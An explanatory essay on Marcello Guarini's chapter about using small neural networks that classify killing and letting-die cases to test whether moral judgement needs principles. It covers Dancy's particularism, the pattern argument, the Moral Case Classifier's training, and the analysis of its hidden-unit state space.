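# Marcello Guarini's "Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics": what small neural networks show about moral principles

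## What dispute does the chapter enter, and why bring in neural networks?

*Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics: Reflections on the Particularism–Generalism Debate* is Marcello Guarini's chapter in *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011), a collection edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, asks whether telling right from wrong requires moral principles or whether skill with particular cases could be enough. Philosophers had debated this for years using arguments and imagined cases. Guarini added small artificial neural networks, which are computer models that learn from examples. He trained them to classify short descriptions of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible, then examined whether they had done so without principles.

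Guarini's chapter appears in a book on machine ethics, but he models ethical reasoning on computers mainly to understand better how humans reason about ethics. He calls this the reflexive motive. He also describes a practical motive, since robots that care for the elderly or for children, and autonomous weapons, will need some ethical sensitivity in their dealings with human beings. The same person, he adds, can have both motives.

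The networks should be judged by the kind of project they serve. A practical project fails if nobody could trust the program with a real patient, but a reflexive project can succeed with a very crude program if it bears on some claim about what moral learning requires. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version of his network as a "crude, simplistic, toy-like approximation" of how people classify situations quickly and without reflection. This crudeness limits the network, but it can still serve his purposes.

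### Principles and cases

Generalists hold that moral reasoning depends on principles, while particularists play down or deny the role of principles and stress particular cases. Guarini calls the dispute between generalism and particularism second-order, meaning that it is about how people reason, or ought to reason, when they try to settle first-order moral questions, such as whether a particular war or lie is wrong.

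The split between generalists and particularists does not follow the familiar schools of ethics. In *Debunking Moral Generalism*, a book-length defence of particularism, Sukristiono (2025) points out that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Immanuel Kant all gave fundamental principles a central place in moral philosophy. Kant would have disagreed with the other two about many acts, but all three are generalists on the second-order question. A generalist and a particularist could in principle agree on every verdict and still disagree about what makes good moral judgement possible.

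The best-known particularist, and the one Guarini mostly has in view, is Jonathan Dancy. In his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles*, Dancy defines particularism as the claim that moral thought and judgement do not depend on "a suitable supply of moral principles". Marrone (2021) quotes this definition in *A particularistic moral mind* and then argues against the view. The definition leaves open that some moral principles are true. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy describes a bolder version, on which no moral principle is defensible, and a more cautious one, on which there may be a few, but they are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person could do without.

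Versions of particularism also differ in subject. In *Problems for hard moral particularism*, Cecchini (2020) distinguishes a claim about moral properties (no law-like generalisations govern them), one about knowledge (moral knowledge does not consist of principles) and one about practice (principles are useless or harmful to someone deciding what to do). A neural network that learns to classify cases bears most directly on the claim about knowledge. None of these claims is relativism. Guarini stresses in a 2013 *Topoi* paper that Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers and denies only that we need rules to find them.

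### Total and contributory standards

How much the particularist denies depends on what counts as a principle. Guarini uses "principle", "rule" and "standard" interchangeably, and in the *Topoi* paper he works with two kinds. A total standard has no exceptions, so the verdict on a case follows deductively from the standard and the facts. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jack killed Jill, then Jack did something wrong. The deduction is also monotonic, which means that no further premise can undo it. If Jill instead killed Jack in self-defence, the standard implies that she acted wrongly, and adding that Jack attacked first doesn't change the verdict.

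On the more modest contributory standard (philosophers also say pro tanto, "to that extent"), a feature counts for or against an action, but other features may outweigh it. Killing counts against what Jill did, and self-defence counts in its favour. If self-defence weighs more, the act is permissible all things considered. The standard still holds in this case, because the killing did count against the act. Guarini distinguishes a strong conception, on which a feature always contributes the same amount, from a weak one, on which the direction stays constant but the amount can vary from case to case. His 2013 argument requires only the weak one.

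Dancy argues that morality cannot consist only of total standards. If every act of type A is wrong under one standard and every act of type B is right under another, an act of both types shows that one of the standards is false. A morality made up of several such standards therefore has no room for real conflicts, in which there are reasons both for and against an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the best form of generalism probably relies on contributory principles. Its classic example is W. D. Ross's 1930 theory, which lists duties, such as justice and promise-keeping, that can each give way to another. Contributory standards are harder to challenge than a total standard such as "all killing is wrong", which a single case of self-defence can call into question without any neural network.

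### Holism about reasons

Dancy also rejects contributory standards, because he is a holist about reasons. He holds that a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. Atomism is the opposite view, that a feature that is a reason in one case is a reason in every other case and always counts the same way. Dancy's favourite illustration of holism comes from outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I also believe I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, then its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

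In the self-defence case, killing still counted against the act but was outweighed. In the drug case nothing is outweighed, because the fact that something looks red now counts against its being red. Dancy thinks that reasons for action can reverse in the same way. That an act is against the law is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if the law interferes in private life and one wants to protest. He sees no cause to expect moral reasons to be different in kind.

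Cecchini, following the philosopher Brad Hooker, is unconvinced by the drug example. Perhaps the general reason always included an unstated clause about standard conditions, or perhaps the fact about the drug is a stronger reason that overrides the ordinary one. The second reply seems strained, because the red look is itself part of the evidence for blue. The first is better, although the generalist then has to explain what the clause contains. Either way, contributory standards are in tension with holism, because a contributory standard about killing allows other considerations to outweigh it but does not allow killing to count in an act's favour.

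### How anyone could learn the difference

If a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, it is hard to see how anyone learns from experience. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy admits that this is the hardest of the objections about rationality he considers. He imagines an adolescent who has never accepted that tact is a virtue until a particular incident shows why it matters. From then on, the adolescent applies the lesson elsewhere. A generalist can say that the adolescent drew a principle from the incident and now uses it, but a particularist needs a different explanation.

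Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned the worry into an argument in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the way our moral verdicts change in response to descriptions of what happened, even when those descriptions contain no moral words. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. When we find out that many more people died as a result, we return to our original judgement.

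Lawton (2015), in *Rational Argument in Moral Philosophy*, sets out the rest of the reasoning, known as the pattern argument. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ descriptively. We learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply the words to new cases. Creatures with limited powers of learning could not do this if right acts had nothing descriptive in common. So there must be a pattern, and anyone who states it in descriptive terms has stated a principle. The particularist could answer that the pattern exists but no descriptive language captures it. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this leads to G. E. Moore's doctrine that moral properties are a distinct kind that cannot be described in natural terms, which they reject.

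Dancy's answer appeared first because, as Lawton explains, he was replying to an early draft. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts for the sake of argument that we acquire moral concepts from instances. He attacks the inference that the instances must then be similar in a way that only a generalist can allow. He could have relied on Moore, but according to Lawton he thought it would be bizarre if a particularist's ability to learn right from wrong depended on a piece of metaphysics. He wanted an example from the natural world of something that learns from cases by some means other than acquiring rules, and he offered two. The first was psychological work on prototypes, which suggests that people classify something as a bird by its closeness to typical birds, without a list of necessary features. The second was the artificial neural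 network.

### What a network is, and what it does when it learns

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a level of activity, expressed as a number, and each connection has a numerical weight that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and uses a fixed formula to turn the total into its own level of activity. In the simplest arrangement, the units form three layers. The input units receive a numerical description of the case, the hidden units lie in the middle, and one or more output units give the answer.

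Training a network means setting its weights. They usually start out more or less random, so the first answers are worthless. The trainer presents a case whose desired answer is known, and a procedure called the training algorithm compares the network's answer with the desired one and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds the weights settle, and the trainer can try the network on cases that were not in the training set. Nobody writes in an instruction such as "if the motive is revenge, answer impermissible", whereas an ordinary computer program would contain lines of that sort. This difference is a large part of why networks appeal to particularists.

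Guarini grants that the training algorithm and the formula that fixes each unit's activity are rules, and so that the network follows rules, but he replies that they are not substantive moral ones. The algorithm specifies how to change a weight in response to an error. It contains nothing about killing, promises or anything else that might count for or against an act. The same procedure would train a network to sort legal cases, a use Guarini himself suggests for his design, and with the labels reversed it would train one to classify murder for money as acceptable. Whatever moral content a trained network has comes from the cases and the verdicts people attach to them. The algorithm is therefore not the kind of principle Jackson, Pettit and Smith were asking for, which would connect descriptive features with right and wrong.

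That answer covers only the network before training. Dancy had a further argument, which Lawton reconstructs, about what the weights amount to after training. Two networks can do a task equally well with quite different weights, so no particular set of weights is the pattern for "right". Nancy Salay objected in 2008 that this does not follow, since one can write the same telephone number in Roman numerals, binary or ordinary digits. She added that if right acts had nothing in common, a network's weights would never settle during training. Both objections seem good, but a network may find a pattern that a person could not write down in a sentence and reason from, and a particularist may not object to patterns of that kind.

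Guarini treats Dancy's suggestion as a hypothesis with two parts. The first is that networks might generalise from learned cases to new ones, and the second is that they might do so without any general rules, principles or standards. One can test the first part by building a network and counting its mistakes. The second is harder to establish, because no score settles it and someone has to look inside the network and interpret what is there. Dancy had mentioned networks without developing the idea. Other philosophers were interested in them too, including Paul Churchland, who in *Rules* looks to models from computational neuroscience for an account of how people store and apply moral knowledge. Guarini, however, built networks with Dancy's hypothesis in mind.

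He did so over more than a decade, beginning with papers in 2005 and 2006. A long article in 2010 questions Dancy's particularism on logical as well as empirical grounds. The chapter followed in 2011, and Guarini later described it and the 2010 article as arguing that there may be a middle ground between the more thoroughgoing forms of particularism and generalism. Two papers from 2013 extend this work to the similarity between moral cases, and he returned to the subject in 2016.

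## How do the networks judge cases, and how well do they do it?

In a small first test of Dancy's suggestion, Guarini trained a network on 22 cases and then tried it on 38 more, according to Wallach (2007), *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, an overview of early attempts to program moral decision-making. The training cases included one in which Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which counted as permissible, and one in which he kills her and makes a lot of money, which counted as impermissible.

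Wallach says the network was "relatively good" at sorting the new cases but gives no error rate. With only two possible verdicts, guessing would get a fair share of the 38 right, so we can't conclude much from the phrase. Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, concludes more cautiously that nontrivial classification "might be possible".

The network was also sensitive to imbalances in its training cases. Guarini usually entered a case in two forms, one with Jack as the killer and one with Jill. Without such matching, Wallach explains, a network of this kind can pick up a bias for or against one sex. If most of the permissible killings in the training set are Jack's, the numbers that stand for Jack help predict the label, and the weights come to reflect that. A person already knows that the name is irrelevant, but the network can learn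 this only from balanced cases. Wallach leaves open whether larger sets of cases would remove such biases. A larger set seems unlikely to help if it is lopsided in the same way.

### Changing a verdict

People also change their minds about cases, sometimes without learning any new facts about them. Guarini calls this reclassification. In his early work, he considered how it could come about through contrast cases, which are alike in most respects but differ in some feature that might matter. Suppose someone accepts that Jack may kill Jill to save innocent lives, but condemns Jill for killing Jack to save innocent lives. The two cases differ only in who kills whom, so unless that difference matters, one of the verdicts has to change.

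Guarini found reclassification "more problematic" than classification. A classifier takes in one case at a time and produces one number, without comparing cases. To use a contrast, a reasoner has to consider two cases together, find where they differ and decide whether the difference justifies different verdicts. A trainer can change the label on Jill's case and retrain the network, which will probably then produce the new verdict, but the trainer has done the comparing. Retraining may also change verdicts that were fine before, since the network uses the same weights for every case.

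Wallach calls the missing ability "reassembly" and explains that the network could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts. Explaining a verdict differs somewhat from reclassifying a case, since people can do either without the other. But revising a verdict by comparing cases requires some access to the features behind it, which a single output number doesn't provide. Wallach reports that Guarini thinks more fully developed artificial moral agents will need to be able to give such rationales.

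### Reading a case one phrase at a time

The network that Guarini describes most fully is a simple recurrent network, a design Jeffrey Elman set out in his 1990 paper "Finding Structure in Time". It takes in a case phrase by phrase, whereas an ordinary three-layer network takes in the whole case at once. To keep track of earlier phrases, it has an extra set of units, called context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous step. Guarini compares them to a working memory.

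His 2013 papers call the network the Moral Case Classifier, or MCC. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. In a network of this type, the activity of the hidden units at step t is

h(t) = f(W x(t) + U h(t − 1))

and the output is

y(t) = g(v · h(t)).

x(t) is the list of numbers that represents the current phrase, and h(t − 1) is the copy in the context units. W, U and v are the weights that training adjusts, while f and g are the fixed formulas that turn a total into a level of activity. Without the term U h(t − 1), the network's output would depend only on the current phrase.

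In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description can add one or more motives and one or more consequences. The six motives include revenge, making money and self-defence. The eight consequences include saving the lives of many innocents and gaining freedom from an imposed burden. With the two names and the two actions, that makes 18 phrases, each with its own pattern of eight numbers. The pattern for "kills" contains nothing about death, so the network can learn only how its presence affects the verdict.

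This small vocabulary allows 65,536 different descriptions, even ignoring the order of the motives and consequences. That is the product of four ways to choose the agent and the action, 64 possible selections of motives (including none) and 256 possible selections of consequences. Many of the descriptions would make little sense, but nobody could label them all by hand, and a network that only stored its training cases would be of little use.

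In one sample case from Guarini's paper on coherence, Jill kills Jack to protect herself and to protect innocent people, and many innocent people survive as a consequence. The network receives the case in six steps, one phrase at a time. The input units first receive the pattern for "Jill". The context units hold nothing about the case yet, so the activity of the hidden units reflects "Jill" alone. The network copies this activity to the context units. When "kills" arrives, the hidden units combine it with the copy, so their new activity depends on both phrases.

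The third phrase is "Jack". His pattern is the same whether he kills or dies, but the context units already reflect "Jill kills", so the network can treat him as the victim. "Jack kills Jill" has the same patterns in a different order and would produce different activity in the hidden units. The two motives follow one at a time, and then the consequence. By the end, the hidden units represent the whole case, and the desired output is 1, for permissible. The desired output is −1, for impermissible, when Jill kills Jack to make money or when Jack, out of revenge, allows Jill to die.

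### Waiting for the end or judging along the way

Guarini tried two training methods, which differ in the output the network should give while a case is incomplete. In straight training, the desired output is 0 until the whole case has arrived, and then 1 or −1. In subcase training, the network learns to classify the case while it is still arriving.

Take the case "Jack kills Jill in self-defence; many innocents suffer". Suppose the trainer thinks that self-defence makes the killing permissible, but that the suffering of many innocents makes it impermissible after all. The desired outputs might then look like this:

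| Phrase | Straight training | Subcase training |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 0 | 0 |
| kills | 0 | 0 |
| Jill | 0 | 0 |
| in self-defence | 0 | 1 |
| many innocents suffer | −1 | −1 |

In subcase training, the verdicts probably begin with the first motive or consequence, rather than with a −1 as soon as "Jack kills Jill" is complete. Guarini writes in the *Topoi* paper that he never trained the network directly on cases like "Jack kills Jill", and every case in the 2013 training set had at least one motive or consequence. If the network had received a verdict after the third phrase, it would in effect have practised on bare killings repeatedly. However, "directly" could also mean only that no complete training case was so short. The trained network classifies bare killings as impermissible. Guarini later relies on that result when he interprets what the network has learned, and the result is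 stronger evidence if the training never supplied that verdict.

Guarini credits the chapter and his 2010 article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, with the finding that subcase training was far better than straight training. Subcase training was always faster where straight training worked, and it succeeded with some networks that straight training could not train. He used it for all the 2013 simulations.

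Part of the explanation may be that straight training can require contradictory outputs for the same phrases. "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" might be a complete case, with a desired output of 1, or the beginning of a longer one, with a desired output of 0, and nothing in the phrases so far indicates which. In subcase training, the desired output is 1 both times. Subcase training also provides more feedback, since a case with two motives and a consequence can yield three verdicts instead of one. The comparison therefore calls for some caution, because the network may learn faster partly from the extra moral judgements that the trainer has to supply for each case.

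Subcase training resembles the way people often hear about an act, as in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example of a broken promise, where the verdict changes because details are added to the description. This differs from the reclassification that gave Guarini trouble in 2006, in which someone can change the verdict on a case without any change in its description.

### The 2013 results

The most detailed figures come from a run Guarini did after the chapter. He trained the MCC on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. He notes in the coherence paper that some of the test cases had no motives or consequences, so they were shorter than any case in the training set.

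Guarini could not get the network to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. With 24, it has 216 adjustable weights on the connections from input to hidden units and from hidden units to output, not counting any from the context units. A network with that many weights could fit 59 cases without learning anything that carries over to others, so its performance on the test cases matters much more than its performance in training.

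Guarini gives exact results for a group of cases in which someone gains freedom from an imposed burden. He modelled these cases on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous argument about abortion. In her example, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who needs your kidneys and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this with pregnancy after rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people accept that you may disconnect yourself, which they see as letting the violinist die, but think that abortion is killing and is wrong even after rape.

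Guarini labelled his cases to match that combination of views, without endorsing it. He labelled allowing someone to die to be free of the burden as permissible, and killing someone to be free of it as impermissible. The training set contained four cases of each kind and the test set 33 of each. The network's classifications matched the labels in all 66 test cases.

Eight examples were thus enough for the MCC to generalise successfully to 66 new cases, but the test was easier than the score suggests. Within this group, the verdict depends only on the action, whatever other motives and consequences the description contains, so a network that responded only to the difference between killing and letting die would also have scored 66 out of 66. Such a network would fail elsewhere, for example on killing in self-defence to save many innocents or on letting someone die out of revenge. The result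 therefore does not show how well the MCC classifies cases in which several features favour different verdicts. "Correct" here means only that the network's verdict matched the label a person had chosen.

### When a case needs a new concept

The MCC can respond only to the features included in a case's description. Guarini's examples "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no stated feature, but a person can see that both violate someone's autonomy. Someone without the concept of autonomy might know that rape and slavery are wrong but notice no further likeness between them. Learning the concept may suddenly change how that person sees these cases and others.

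To get a network to do the same, one could redescribe all the relevant training cases so that they mention autonomy, and then train it on them again. Guarini doubts that this is psychologically plausible, because retraining on a whole set takes time, whereas people can quickly come to see things differently. He suggests instead training the existing network further on a handful of new cases that mention autonomy. A separate system would then examine each description, including the old ones, and add any violation of autonomy it found before passing it to the network. Old cases could then receive new verdicts without full retraining.

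Guarini admits that this is sketchy and too simple, and he isn't sure that the extra training would be quick. Information also flows only from the separate system to the classifier, whereas a person's view of whether an act is wrong may influence whether they think autonomy is at issue. Seven years after the 2006 paper, the classifier still couldn't change its verdict on an old case on its own.

### Effects of order

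The MCC takes in a case phrase by phrase, and it has to be sensitive to order to distinguish "Jack kills Jill" from "Jill kills Jack". But the same mechanism can make the order of the other phrases affect the verdict. Morally, it shouldn't matter whether the case mentions first that Jill acted in self-defence or that many innocents suffered, but a network that carries traces of earlier phrases forward could give different verdicts on the two versions.

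People are also subject to order effects, in which the order they receive information affects what they make of it. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, cite earlier research on such effects in the moral judgements of professional philosophers and other people. They regard some order effects as local failures of intelligence, but hypothesize that the processes that make these failures possible may also have very desirable effects.

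Guarini and Benko compared two neural networks that classify moral situations. Only one was subject to order effects, meaning that its verdict could depend on the order of the facts. That network had advantages in learning and was better at reaching the right verdict despite noise, which is random disturbance such as small errors in the numbers that represent a phrase. Switching to the other design would remove the order effects but lose these advantages, which Guarini and Benko think are hard to ignore in a model of intelligence. But a comparison of two networks cannot rule out a third design that learns just as well and gives the same verdict whatever the order of the facts.

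## Do the networks manage without moral principles?

Nobody gives Guarini's networks a moral rule, but he thinks training builds some general standards into their weights. He looks for a middle ground between particularism and generalism that treats neither principles nor cases as primary. He later wrote that he argued for this in the 2011 chapter by examining how a network's internal representations develop during training. Understanding that development requires noticing both how the training cases vary in complexity and which generalities are implicit in the way the network arranges them. The network doesn't contain sentences expressing those generalities. Guarini adds that he isn't insisting the approach is correct.

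There are three separate questions here: does anyone state standards to the network, do its weights contain standards implicitly, and does a reasoner who reflects on verdicts and revises them need stated standards? Guarini and Dancy can agree that the network learned from cases and labels alone, but they disagree about what the weights contain and what reflection requires.

### Standards short enough to use

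Guarini calls a claim or a list of conditions surveyable if someone could use it as a premise in practical reasoning. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he describes a surveyable standard as one of limited length and complexity. A statement about killing with ten thousand exceptions might be true, but nobody could reason from it. If "principle" just means a true description of when killing counts against an act, Guarini is willing to say that in this case there is a contributory principle but no contributory standard.

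The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) draws a related distinction between principles that explain and principles that guide. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but "have a diversified portfolio" gives an investor more guidance. Surveyability matters mainly for principles that guide.

Two kinds of conditions could make a standard too long. The first kind, which philosophers call enablers and disablers, settles whether a feature counts in its usual direction at all. Having promised to do something normally counts in favour of doing it, but not if doing it is impossible. The second kind, amplifiers and attenuators, changes only how much a feature counts, and Guarini's example is planning. If bank robbers plan in detail how to kill the tellers even if the tellers don't resist, the planning makes the killing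 worse. If a country under attack plans how to kill invading soldiers within the laws of war, the planning may make the killing less bad, because it keeps the killing under control. Guarini admits that people's intuitions about such examples vary.

A weak contributory standard specifies only the direction in which a feature counts, so it can hold even if the list of amplifiers and attenuators is unsurveyable. But if the list of enablers and disablers is unsurveyable, we can say only that killing sometimes counts against an act and sometimes doesn't, and the standard fails. Guarini's position therefore still allows context to matter a great deal. He calls reasons more "nonlocal" the more a feature's contribution depends on other features. Atomism is at one end of this scale and the strongest holism is at the other, and he thinks reasons can be somewhat nonlocal without being holistic.

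### Principles in the structure of a system

A system might also contain unstated standards. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed an idea of this kind in two papers that Guarini cites in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*. In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment* (2007), they respond to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that people generally reach moral judgements through gut-level, emotional intuition. On his view, the reasons people give for a judgement afterwards tend to be confabulations that played no part in producing it. Horgan and Timmons reply that the standing structure of a person's cognitive system embodies the information in moral principles. This information helps to cause particular judgements automatically, so the reasons people give later can be the real ones. In support, they point out that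 making a moral judgement and then giving reasons for it doesn't feel jarring.

The idea applies easily to a trained network. Its weights are a standing structure, since they stay the same from case to case and help produce every verdict. Guarini uses similar language when he describes contributory standards as "morphologically implemented" in the way the network distributes its cases.

Horgan and Timmons's other paper, *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), starts from a long-standing problem in cognitive science, which is to explain how a system that follows programmable rules could work out which of its knowledge is relevant. They argue that this problem supports the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematize morality, and that people can master morality anyway. So they are not defending a complete code of exceptionless rules, and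 principles that operate automatically without forming such a code would fit well in Guarini's middle ground.

If principles operate automatically, though, people may not know which ones they are using. The philosopher Christian Miller finds the account more plausible than Haidt's but worries that it could support scepticism about whether we understand our own motivating reasons. This is less of a problem with a small network, because an investigator can record the activity of every hidden unit.

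### The violinist and the pregnancy

Guarini did this in 2013 with the cases based on Thomson's violinist, in which he had labelled letting die to escape a burden as permissible and killing to escape one as impermissible. In his companion paper, he follows one of the killings in detail. Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, which frees her from being bedridden for nine months and from an invasion of privacy. The case stands for the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy after rape, with "Jack" as the fetus. The network outputs "impermissible", as it was trained to do.

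To see how the network represents this case, Guarini examined its state space, which has one dimension for each of the 24 hidden units. Each case is a point in the space, and closer points can be read as more similar cases. Training didn't specify which cases are similar, so the arrangement is a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini compares this with how children learn to recognise similarities without adults teaching them in great detail which things are alike.

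People can't visualize 24 dimensions, so Guarini used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes so that the first captures as much of the variation among the cases as possible, the second as much of the rest as possible, and so on. He drew all 326 cases as coloured cones whose position, size, direction and colours show 14 of these components. The first component alone separates the verdicts, with permissible cases on one side of zero and impermissible cases, including the abortion case, on the other.

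He then measured how far the abortion case lies from each group, using Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a point to the centre of a cluster, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in that direction. For a case x and a cluster with mean m, the formula is

d = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)],

where S is the cluster's covariance matrix, a table of how its members vary along each dimension and how those variations go together. In one dimension, d is just the number of standard deviations between the case and the mean. By this measure, the abortion case is closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classifies it as impermissible.

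Guarini considers three explanations of the verdict on killings of this kind. The first is that killing counts in favour of the act and freedom from the burden counts against it. The second is that killing counts against the act and freedom counts in its favour, but killing outweighs freedom. The third is that killing to escape a burden counts against the act as a single unit, and its parts contribute nothing separately.

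The network classified killings described without further detail as impermissible, which makes it hard to argue that killing in general counts in an act's favour. Guarini also replaced the action with a pattern of numbers that the network had never received in training, leaving a description like "Jill [blank] Jack; freedom from an imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible. Taken separately, then, killing seems to count against an act and freedom from an imposed burden in its favour.

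He infers that they do so in combination too, but with different strengths at different stages. Freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the weights that produce the hidden representation. In the weights that lead to the output, each factor keeps its direction, but killing outweighs freedom. In an invented example where positive numbers favour permissibility, killing contributes −3 at the hidden layer and −5 at the output, allowing someone to die −1 at both, and freedom from a burden +4 and then +2.

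| Description | Hidden layer | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Kills, nothing else | −3 | −5 |
| Blank action, freedom from burden | +4 | +2 |
| Allows to die, freedom from burden | +3 | +1 |
| Kills, freedom from burden | +1 | −3 |

Only the last description changes sign. A weak contributory standard can describe this pattern, but a strong one can't, because killing counts for more at the output than at the hidden layer. The real network doesn't simply add up one score per feature.

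The case in the companion paper also involves more than killing and a burden. It has two other consequences, freedom from being bedridden and freedom from an invasion of privacy. Guarini attributes the case's position partly to these, because many training cases with such features were permissible. We therefore can't tell from this one case's position how much the burden contributed to it.

The arrangement of the other cases is better evidence. In general, the more a description contains of killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents, the further the case lies towards the impermissible end of the first component. Self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering move cases the other way. Similarly, permissible cases score high on the fifth component if they involve freedom from a burden or the saving of many innocent lives, and higher still if they involve both.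 The regular effect of adding a single feature would be hard to explain if features counted only in indivisible combinations.

### How far can context go?

Dancy distinguishes a moderate holism from an extreme one, and Guarini divides the extreme version further. According to one version, which he calls ultra holism, only the case as a whole counts for or against an act. He objects that similarity between cases comes in degrees and depends on what the cases have in common. If the parts of a case contribute nothing, no pair of cases is more alike than any other. He compares this to three cases at the corners of an equilateral triangle, all equally far apart. Knowing the verdicts on old cases would then not help with a new one.

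On extreme holism, features contribute individually within a particular case but have no default direction that carries over to the next. Suppose someone has judged one case involving a promise and a rescue and another involving a lie and a theft, and now meets a case with a promise and a lie. To use what they have learned, they need to take the promise's direction from the first case and the lie's from the second. But that amounts to giving each feature a default direction, which is moderate holism. If they can't do this, Guarini argues, they have to store every verdict separately, as in a lookup table.

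Dancy's best reply, in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, suggests that an experienced moral judge knows a range of ways in which a feature can matter. He compares this with knowing how to use the word "and". It often joins two statements, but it does something else in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher". Competent speakers can handle all these uses, though in his view no core meaning unites them. In the same way, someone who understands cruelty can recognise differences it makes in situations unlike any they have met. Earlier cases show how a feature might well count in a new case, but they don't settle the matter.

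This seems to answer the complaint about lookup tables, since a person can carry a range of possible contributions from case to case, but it doesn't explain how the person picks the right one. A network that could pick the right one would need weights that respond to context in some regular way. The dispute would then be about whether anyone could state that regularity briefly enough to use it.

Moderate holism allows default reasons. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, quote Dancy's metaphor that some reasons "arrive switched on", though circumstances can switch them off. Other reasons need a suitable context to switch them on. McKeever and Ridge argue that particularists need this kind of distinction because holism otherwise threatens to put pain on a level with the colour of someone's shoelaces, which could also matter in the right circumstances. Dancy's test for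 a default reason is that it needs no explanation when it counts in its usual way, but does when it departs from that default.

Guarini challenges this test with a story in which a large person is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the others can save themselves only by killing that person. In a second version, they need only wound the person gravely, and in a third, they need only ask the person to make a little effort. Morally, the killing is more like the wounding than like the request. This makes sense if killing still counts against the act, although the lives saved outweigh it. If killing stopped counting against the act because it saved the others, the large moral difference between killing and asking would be hard to explain. Yet Guarini reports that when he says killing still counts in such cases, his colleagues often press him to explain why, so a default reason sometimes needs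 explaining even when it counts in its default way.

Dancy could accept everything Guarini says about the cave, since moderate holism requires only that a default can change, not that it changes in this case. The objection to the explanation test isn't decisive either. According to McKeever and Ridge, Dancy means that a default reason doesn't need any further feature of the situation to make it count. That can be true even if we have to persuade a doubtful colleague that the reason counts.

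But McKeever and Ridge think this version of the distinction fails as well. Suppose pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is sadistic. One can say that sadism defeats this reason or that the reason requires the absence of sadism, and they see no real difference between the two descriptions. If so, there is no fact about whether pleasure counts in favour of an act by default. Guarini's approach avoids the difficulty because he puts enablers and disablers on one list and asks only whether the list is surveyable.

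### What the modeller put in

Guarini chose both the features and the verdicts. The network received each phrase as a separate unit, so it is less surprising that the units make separate contributions. If killing always counted against an act in his labels, a network that learned them well would probably reflect that. The result suggests that weights can contain something like contributory standards, but it is much weaker evidence about whether human morality has that structure. A harder test would include features that count against an act in some cases and for it in others, like Dancy's example of breaking a law in protest, and check whether a network could generalise from a few such cases.

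To handle features that a description leaves out, such as a violation of autonomy, Guarini suggests that several networks together might set up a richer state space than one can. This is a reasonable defence of state spaces as an approach, but it doesn't make up for the choices behind this network.

The choice of distance measure matters too. Mahalanobis distance accounts for a group's spread, so a widely spread group can count as nearer even when its centre is further away. In an invented one-dimensional example, the permissible cases have a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A case at 0.5 is closer to the impermissible mean in plain units (2.5 against 4.5), but closer to the permissible mean in standard deviations (about 1.1 against 2.5).

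Guarini knows of no research on which measure fits people's judgements of moral similarity, and he would accept a better one. He chose Mahalanobis distance partly because it doesn't require the cases to follow a normal distribution. More importantly, he argues that contributory standards are compatible with many measures, so a holist would also have to explain similarity without any such standards. This reply works well against ultra holism but less well against moderate holists, who agree that individual features contribute.

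The mismatch between the distance and the verdict may also have a simpler explanation than a change in how much killing counts. The output depends on a single weighted sum of the hidden units' activity, so differences between cases that leave this sum unchanged don't affect it. Mahalanobis distance reflects differences along all 24 dimensions. The abortion case could therefore resemble the permissible cases mainly in ways that don't affect the output.

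Describing the network in terms of standards also may not capture what produces its verdicts. Guarini claims only that it is useful to think of the network as having implicit standards. Horgan and Timmons make the stronger claim that embodied principles help to cause people's judgements. One could test the stronger claim for a network by altering the hidden activity associated with killing and checking whether the verdicts change as the standard predicts.

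The blank-action test is a step in this direction, but an unfamiliar pattern may not be neutral. If its eight numbers resembled those for "allows to die", the output might be permissible for that reason alone, so it would be worth trying many different blanks. The test also removes killing from the description, so it can't show how killing changes the burden's contribution when both are present.

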